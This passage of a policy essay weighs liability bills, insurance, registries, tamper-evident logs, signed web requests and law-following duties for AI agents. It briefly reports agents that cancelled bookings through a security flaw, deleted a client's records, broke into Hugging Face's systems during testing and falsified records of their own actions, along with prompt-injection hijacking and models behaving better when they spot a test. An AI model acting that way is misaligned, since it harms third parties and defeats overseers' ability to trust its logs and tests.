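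A rule for a few large companies can reach many small builders, as China has shown. It introduced a rule on humanlike AI services in July 2026. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom humanlike agents in their apps before the rule took effect, so officials didn't have to track down the people who had made those agents.

However, that rule is much narrower than a general rule on agents. It covers services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and customer-service bots without such interaction are outside it, according to the Hong Kong news agency report 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Switching off a whole feature is also imprecise, since users probably lost harmless characters along with any harmful ones.

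Regulating model companies works less well when the danger comes from the scaffold. When the bookkeeping agent deleted the contractor's records, the firm and the start-up were better placed than the model provider to prevent the loss, yet current rules give them few duties before a loss happens.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate through their providers, who lose control of downloaded copies. A regulator can still require tests before release, and hosting companies can cut off customers who misuse a model. But neither measure would stop someone who retrains a downloaded model and runs it on their own computers.

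It's unclear what share of agents runs on open-weight models. Even if the share is small, these agents could cause much of the deliberate harm, because someone who plans to break into booking systems has good reason to choose a model that nobody else can monitor or switch off. Careless owners don't have that reason, so regulating model companies would do more about people like the Australian gym customer, whose agent ran on Claude, than about a ticket tout who has trained a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests.

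## Would stricter liability, registration or technical identification close the gaps?

To recover its $9,000, the theatre has to find whoever is responsible for the agent, win a claim against them and collect the money. Stricter liability would make the claim easier to win. Registries, logs and signed web requests could help the theatre find the right defendant, and compulsory insurance could help it collect. A rule that agents must refuse to break the law might have saved the bookings.

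The table shows how far each measure would probably reach the five builders who might have made the theatre's agent.

| Measure | Frontier model company | Start-up on a rented model | Firm on an enterprise platform | Individual running an open-source agent | Foreign open-weight provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | Yes | Yes, up to what it owns | Yes, if the law covers deployers | Only if the victim can find them | On paper |
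| Compulsory insurance | Yes, except for the largest losses | Yes | Yes | Only if someone checks | Only if it does business locally |
| Registry of agents | Yes | Yes, if registering brings benefits | Through the platform | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Tamper-evident logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | They can delete the logs | No, it can't see how people use the model |
| Signed web requests | Yes | Yes | Through the platform | Only if they choose to | No, it doesn't send the requests |
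| Duty to build agents that refuse illegal acts | Yes | Partly through the rented model | Partly through the rented model | Until they retrain the model | Until someone retrains the model |

### Three liability bills in Congress

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking a specific promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had "exercised all possible care".

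The bill would remove several obstacles for the building contractor whose records the bookkeeping agent deleted. It counts financial injury as harm, so the contractor's $400,000 loss would qualify. It also treats "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, which would make it harder for the start-up to argue that nobody designed the agent to confuse two folders. The start-up's $12,000 liability cap might not protect it from the bookkeeping firm, because the bill makes unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable.

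The contractor would still have to prove a defect. For a design claim, they would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A recycle bin for deleted files would be a good candidate. The bill doesn't give a separate test for its strict liability claim. If courts borrowed the test for design claims, "strict" liability would be nearly as hard to establish as negligence.

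A drafting problem might also keep the contractor out of court. The bill's headings refer to harm to businesses, but its section on lawsuits allows only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general to sue. A contractor who trades under their own name could probably sue, but a contracting company, or the company that owns the theatre, apparently couldn't.

The AI Agent Accountability Act is much narrower. It would amend the main federal hacking law. Because that law requires intent, it protects most people whose agents break into a system unasked. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the bill, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described it a day later as still planned.

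According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a bill from US senators would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards. For operators, the test is closer to recklessness, which means knowing about a danger and going ahead anyway. Roll Call, writing before the senators released the details, described recklessness as the test for developers too. The difference matters because carelessness is much easier to prove than recklessness.

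Under this bill, Hugging Face wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to break in. OpenAI knew its agents could hack because it was testing that ability, so the case would depend on whether the way it isolated them was a reasonable safeguard. The bill wouldn't help the contractor, because the bookkeeping agent had permission to delete files.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the third proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service), as a discussion draft on 7 October. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The theatre is such a third party, because it never agreed to deal with the agent. If victims also didn't have to prove a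 defect, the CLAIM Act would go well beyond the AI LEAD Act.

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### What strict liability would change

A company that uses explosives near houses has to pay for the damage however careful it was, because care can't remove all the danger. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, makes the same case for the most advanced models. It argues that victims can't prove fault when a few companies keep the evidence about design and training to themselves. It also accuses those companies of using contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses that can't test or fix the model.

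Some lawyers have started to take the comparison seriously. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, but usually only to uncommon ones that carry a high risk of physical harm. Testing a model that can attack a hospital's computers might qualify, but selling a booking agent almost certainly wouldn't, because booking agents are common and mostly put money at risk.

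Several proposals therefore cover only severe harm. The law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths connected to AI cyber incidents, according to LaCasse. He suggested letting victims of other losses sue developers and deployers under the hacking law. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute would apply to catastrophic harm, such as 100 or more deaths, and wouldn't require proof of negligence or a defect. Neither version of strict liability would help the theatre or the contractor.

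A broader version would compensate more people, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent more accidents. In the earlier example, 1,000 bookkeeping firms could reasonably skip a $10,000 approval step because each firm's expected loss was only $4,000 a year. They would still skip it if they had to pay for every loss. About ten clients a year would still lose their records, but the firms would pay them about $4 million in total instead of nothing.

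Strict liability would also give the firms a reason to look for cheaper safeguards. The $500 recycle bin, for example, would save each firm more than $3,000 a year. A firm without one could lose a negligence case only if the client discovered that the recycle bin was possible and proved that leaving it out was careless. Under strict liability, the firm has to do that research itself. This seems the best argument for applying strict liability to agents, because their makers know far more than their victims about which safeguards would have worked.

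### Innovation, open source and causation

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Strict liability would raise prices. If the bookkeeping agent's maker had to cover an expected loss of $4,000 per customer, it would have to charge about that much more. A firm that saves $30,000 a year in staff time would still buy the agent. A firm that saves $3,000 wouldn't, but its expected loss from using the agent is larger than its savings.

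The objection is stronger when a product benefits people who don't pay for it. A free security tool might protect thousands of websites and damage a few. Under strict liability, its maker would owe compensation for the damage but earn nothing from the protection, and so might withdraw the tool.

The AI LEAD Act counts as a developer anyone who designs or codes an AI system for other people to use, with no exception for free software. Someone who spent a weekend fixing the calendar function in OpenClaw, an open-source project, could be sued. An exemption like the EU's for volunteers would avoid this, and victims would lose little because an unpaid volunteer rarely has enough money to compensate them.

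It is harder to decide whether to exempt companies that release open-weight models. LawAI, a research institute, suggests that Congress consider strict liability for harm from malicious use of openly released or stolen models, or a duty to keep model weights secure. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged lawmakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen cyber defences and transparency.

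Strict liability for every malicious use would come close to the ban those companies fear, because a provider couldn't estimate what strangers might do with its model over the next ten years. A duty to test for dangerous abilities before release would be easier to meet, but it would do less for victims if the provider tested properly and a criminal retrained the model anyway.

Causation is a problem in every version because a victim still has to connect the harm to the defendant. If three companies' agents together deleted the contractor's records, each maker could argue that the other two caused the loss.

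The AI LEAD Act would help less than it first appears, because its rule on shared fault limits each party's liability to the portion of harm it caused. The limit applies even though the developer and the deployer can be "jointly and severally" liable under the rule, which normally lets a victim collect the whole amount from either. The contractor would have to work out each party's portion from the defendants' own logs.

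The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill also allows joint liability, with shares based on each party's contribution. The contractor would be better off if it could collect the full $400,000 and leave the companies to argue about their shares afterwards.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* deals better with a defendant who is broke or abroad. If the victim can't make the developer answer for the harm, the deployer can be liable in its place and may then seek repayment from the developer. A travel firm would have a good reason to check whether its start-up developer can pay for mistakes. Foreign developers would also have to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers, and the attorney general would keep a public list of those people, so the theatre would at least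 know where to send its claim.

### The EU's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that would have made two parts of a victim's case easier to prove. Victims would still have had to show fault, so the directive wouldn't have created strict liability.

Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If the theatre had shown that the start-up broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the breach probably influenced what the agent did, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the agent's behaviour unless the start-up proved otherwise. For a system outside the high-risk class, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation was excessively difficult to prove.

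In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. This year's incidents have revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law. He said they are concerned that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run experiments that cause harm.

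The concern about businesses is well founded. Only individuals can claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national negligence rules. The withdrawn directive would have covered companies too.

Bringing back the old text would only partly solve the theatre's problem. A ticket agent isn't high-risk, so the theatre couldn't have used the disclosure rule to get the start-up's logs. A new proposal would do more if it extended the disclosure rule to any agent that can spend money, change records or run commands on other people's systems.

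### A builder with $50,000 and a $5 million risk

No liability rule can make a defendant pay money it doesn't have. Suppose a developer's company has assets of $50,000 and sells an agent that could cause $5 million in damage. The most the company can lose is

$50,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 1% of the damage.

The victims bear the other 99%. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it affects safety as well as compensation. Suppose the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a $2,000 safeguard would cut that chance to 0.1%.

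| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected damage to everyone | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Expected loss to the company | $500 | $50 | $450 |

The safeguard is well worth having for everyone except the company, which would spend $2,000 to save $450. Changing the rule from negligence to strict liability would do little to change that. Strict liability works far better for the theatre's $9,000 loss, which the same company could pay in full.

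Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. If the law required $1 million of cover, a premium equal to the expected payout would be $10,000 a year without the safeguard and $1,000 with it. The safeguard and the policy together would then cost $3,000, compared with $10,000 for the policy alone. Weil recommended insurance requirements for dangerous AI in an earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

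This depends on insurers being able to tell safe agents from dangerous ones. If the insurer can't see whether the company installed the safeguard, it will charge the same premium either way, and the company will leave the safeguard out to save $2,000. There is evidence of this problem in car insurance. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that compulsory insurance in American states reduced the number of uninsured drivers but traffic deaths rose, apparently because insured drivers took less care.

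Insurers have little history to work from when they price cover for AI agents. They have records of millions of young drivers, for example, but nothing similar for bookkeeping agents. A new model can also change the risk suddenly, and a fault in one popular model could lead thousands of policyholders to claim in the same week.

Some insurers are instead excluding AI risks from their cover. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including professional liability. If the bookkeeping firm's policy had an exclusion like that, the firm would have to pay the contractor from its own funds.

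Other companies see a market in insuring agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with an audit against its own safety standard. Such audits could lower premiums for careful builders, but there is little public evidence yet on whether agents that pass cause fewer losses.

A law that made insurance compulsory before enough insurers would sell it could shut small developers out and leave the market to the largest companies. It would be more sensible to start with agents that can move large sums or run commands on outside systems, and to require a modest minimum of coverage. The largest losses need a different arrangement. American nuclear plant operators, for example, buy private insurance and must also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any plant.

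Someone also has to check for an insurance policy. Police can check a car's insurance by looking up its number plate, but agents have no equivalent. A payment company or a cloud host could ask for proof of insurance before giving a business's agent access. A person running OpenClaw at home on a downloaded model could avoid both.

### Registries

Senator Mark Warner's proposal would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission. The *AI AGENT Act* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026) describes a regulator that could move quickly both to approve new services and to act against products that abuse consumers' trust. Competition is one of the draft's main aims, as shown by its full name, which CBS News gives as the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act.

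The draft would guarantee agents, presumably those on the registry, secure access to certain large online platforms, which could persuade companies to register. Perplexity, for example, would have a strong reason to put Comet through the FTC's checks, since Amazon could no longer simply shut it out. In exchange, Comet would have to act in its users' interests and show websites that it had valid authorisation.

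The same incentive wouldn't work on everyone. A ticket tout whose agent attacks booking systems has no use for government approval. The theatre is also far too small to count as a large platform, so the access rules might not apply to its website.

A registry also identifies products better than the people who run them. An entry for OpenClaw would list a foundation's address, but the theatre would need to know which of perhaps 500,000 running copies cancelled its bookings. Requiring every user to register a copy would be very hard to enforce and would create a government list of people who use a popular kind of software.

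China has the most experience of registering AI services, but its filing lists don't show whether registered services cause less harm, and there seems to be no better evidence elsewhere. The main argument for Warner's registry is therefore that it would be useful to companies and shoppers.

### Inventories and logs

An inventory is a private registry in which an organisation lists its own agents, what each may do and who is responsible for it. Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, federal standards would call for one. A small firm could compile one in an afternoon, and if the bookkeeping firm had done so, someone reading it might have noticed that three agents could archive, clear and overwrite the same files.

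Logs of what each agent did are useful in court only if nobody could have secretly changed them. A common way to expose tampering is to give every entry a fingerprint, a short string that software calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an entry, recalculating the fingerprints gives different results from those recorded for that entry and every later one.

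The firm could still rewrite the whole log and recalculate every fingerprint. To prevent this, it can send each day's last fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor or its insurer. The outsider can later check the log against that fingerprint and doesn't need to read any of the firm's files before then.

None of this guarantees that an entry was true when the software wrote it, because a false entry would also get a valid fingerprint. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The storage company's system, or another tool outside the agent's control, should therefore record the deletion separately.

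Logs also have to be kept. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights and measurements of how their systems ran, according to Rep. Lieu's office. At the September Senate hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, recommended requiring developers to disclose their incident logs to third parties. These proposals would give an investigator at OpenAI much better evidence.

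For smaller businesses, the deployer should keep the logs, because it already holds most of the data. Regulators couldn't read every bookkeeping firm's logs and shouldn't try, but they could inspect a sample. Otherwise, the logs would matter when a court or an insurer asked for them after an accident. If a business had lost its logs, a court could presume that they would have supported the victim, which would give businesses a strong reason to keep them.

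Agents' logs pose a considerable privacy risk. The log of an agent that books travel might show where a customer sleeps, whom she meets and how she pays. An assistant that reads email could produce a log more revealing than a diary, and a thief who stole it would have all that information in one place.

Deleting logs quickly protects customers but hurts victims who discover a loss late. The EU's AI Act will require businesses that use high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months, but the contractor might not notice the missing folder until the tax return is due, when the logs could already be gone. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a short record of payments, deletions and other hard-to-reverse actions for several years, and to delete the full text of conversations much sooner.

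### What a website can learn from a request

The start-up's log doesn't help the theatre until it knows which start-up to ask. Every request to a website carries a label naming the software that sent it, but the sender writes the label and can put anything there.

The *AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, reports that seven of the 30 agents it covers publish stable identifiers that websites can look for, while six imitate ordinary browsers. For 21, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells outsiders by default that it is an AI. These groups overlap. Some agents may disclose more than their documents indicate, but website owners can't plan around undocumented disclosure.

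A signed request is much harder to fake. It works like this when a company's agent visits the theatre's site:

1. The company creates a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the company's software uses the private key to calculate a signature from parts of the request, such as the theatre's web address and the time.
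3. The software sends the request with the signature and a pointer to the public key.
4. The theatre's server fetches the public key and checks the signature. If someone has changed the signed parts, the check fails. An expiry time limits how long a thief could reuse a copied request.

A valid signature shows that a request came from someone who holds the company's private key. OpenAI already signs ChatGPT Agent's requests using an internet standard published in 2024. In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group to adapt the method for automated visitors to websites.

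### Why a signature doesn't show who gave the order

ChatGPT Agent's customers all act through OpenAI's service, so a signature identifies OpenAI but not the customer. A theatre that wanted to know who had sought seats at a sold-out play would have to ask OpenAI, which could match the time of the request with an account. This is much better than having only a home internet address, but it depends on OpenAI's records and cooperation.

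Even the account holder may not have ordered the attack. They might have asked for any available tickets, and the agent might have found the flaw unprompted. Instructions hidden on another website could also have hijacked the agent. The signature would be valid in both cases.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, suggests giving each running instance of a system its own identifier, so that two customers' sessions would have different ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, discusses binding an agent's actions to the legal identity of a person or company. An identifier could work like a number plate, so that only a trusted record-keeper could look up the owner's name.

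The agent needs a second credential, from the user, to prove the order itself. Suppose the customer logs in to a bank and approves a purchase of two tickets for up to $150 before midnight. The bank issues a signed permission with those limits, and the agent presents it along with the company's signature. The theatre could then see that a real account holder had approved a purchase but no cancellations. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records of this kind for shopping.

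Standards bodies in China and the United States both published work on agent identity in 2026. If the resulting systems don't work together, an agent may need a different credential for every country or payment network.

Anyone running an agent at home can also create a pair of keys. The agent's signature would show that two visits were made with the same key, which helps a website build up trust or block a troublesome visitor, but it wouldn't give the theatre the owner's name. An owner who wanted to hide could also leave out the signature, so that the agent looked like a person using a browser.

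Websites could respond by refusing unsigned visitors, but that would shut out ordinary people along with the agents. They could instead ask for a signature only before a risky step, such as changing many bookings at once. (A better booking system would have refused to let an outsider cancel a whole evening's bookings in the first place.)

Honest companies also have a reason to hide their agents, since Amazon could have blocked Comet if Perplexity had labelled its traffic. As long as websites use identification mainly to keep agents out, identified agents will be disadvantaged. Warner's guarantee of access would help, because agents would then benefit from being recognisable. A small website should still be free to refuse agents it can't afford to serve.

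Nobody appears to have measured whether identifiers reduce the harm agents do. The nearest precedent is email, where services have checked signatures for years to see which domain sent a message. This makes it harder to impersonate a bank, but it hasn't ended spam, because spammers can register their own domains and sign their messages correctly.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

Finding an agent's owner matters less if the agent won't cancel other people's bookings. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose designing agents to refuse illegal acts in high-stakes settings, even when the user orders them. They worry about agents that serve their users loyally without regard for the law, particularly when the users are governments. A corrupt official who wants to spy on opponents needs staff, some of whom may refuse or talk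 to a journalist, and using an obedient agent instead would remove that check.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties on AI agents themselves, although nobody could fine or imprison one. A regulator might require evidence that an agent follows the law before a government department could use it. The proposal focuses on a broad set of important laws, such as central parts of criminal and constitutional law. They point out that today's models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so programmers don't have to translate every statute into code.

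However, the law is often unclear. To avoid defying the first court ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity, Comet's agent would have had to refuse thousands of shoppers for five months over conduct that the appeals court didn't consider hacking.

An agent could refuse only clear violations and ask a person about the rest. Cancelling strangers' bookings through a security flaw would be a clear violation almost anywhere. But asking a person brings back the problem of careless approvals, and a user who badly wants the tickets will probably say yes.

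Unjust laws are a deeper problem. In a country where it is a crime to criticise the ruler, a strictly law-following agent would refuse to help someone publish a complaint. People sometimes break such laws, and later generations often admire them for it. Refusing is less harmful than reporting the user to the police, and the user could still write the complaint alone. The risk grows if agents do most office work, because a government could then change how millions of them behave by passing one statute.

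Limiting the duty to serious crimes that nearly every country recognises, such as fraud, theft and breaking into computers, would avoid many of these cases. It would also settle most disputes over which country's law applies when the user is in Miami, the company in California and the website in Berlin.

Model companies could put this into practice more easily than anyone else, since training one model affects every agent built on it. Peter Steinberger said the latest leading models would usually refuse to do what the gym agent did, which is encouraging, but it is one developer's opinion. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason for caution, though OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on the models involved.

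A regulator could collect better evidence by giving an agent a copy of the theatre's booking system with a planted flaw, asking it for seats to a sold-out play and recording how often it used the flaw. The test would have to look real, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would on a real website. The regulator would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model or its tools. Even then, someone could retrain an open-weight model after the test to remove its refusals, without telling anybody.
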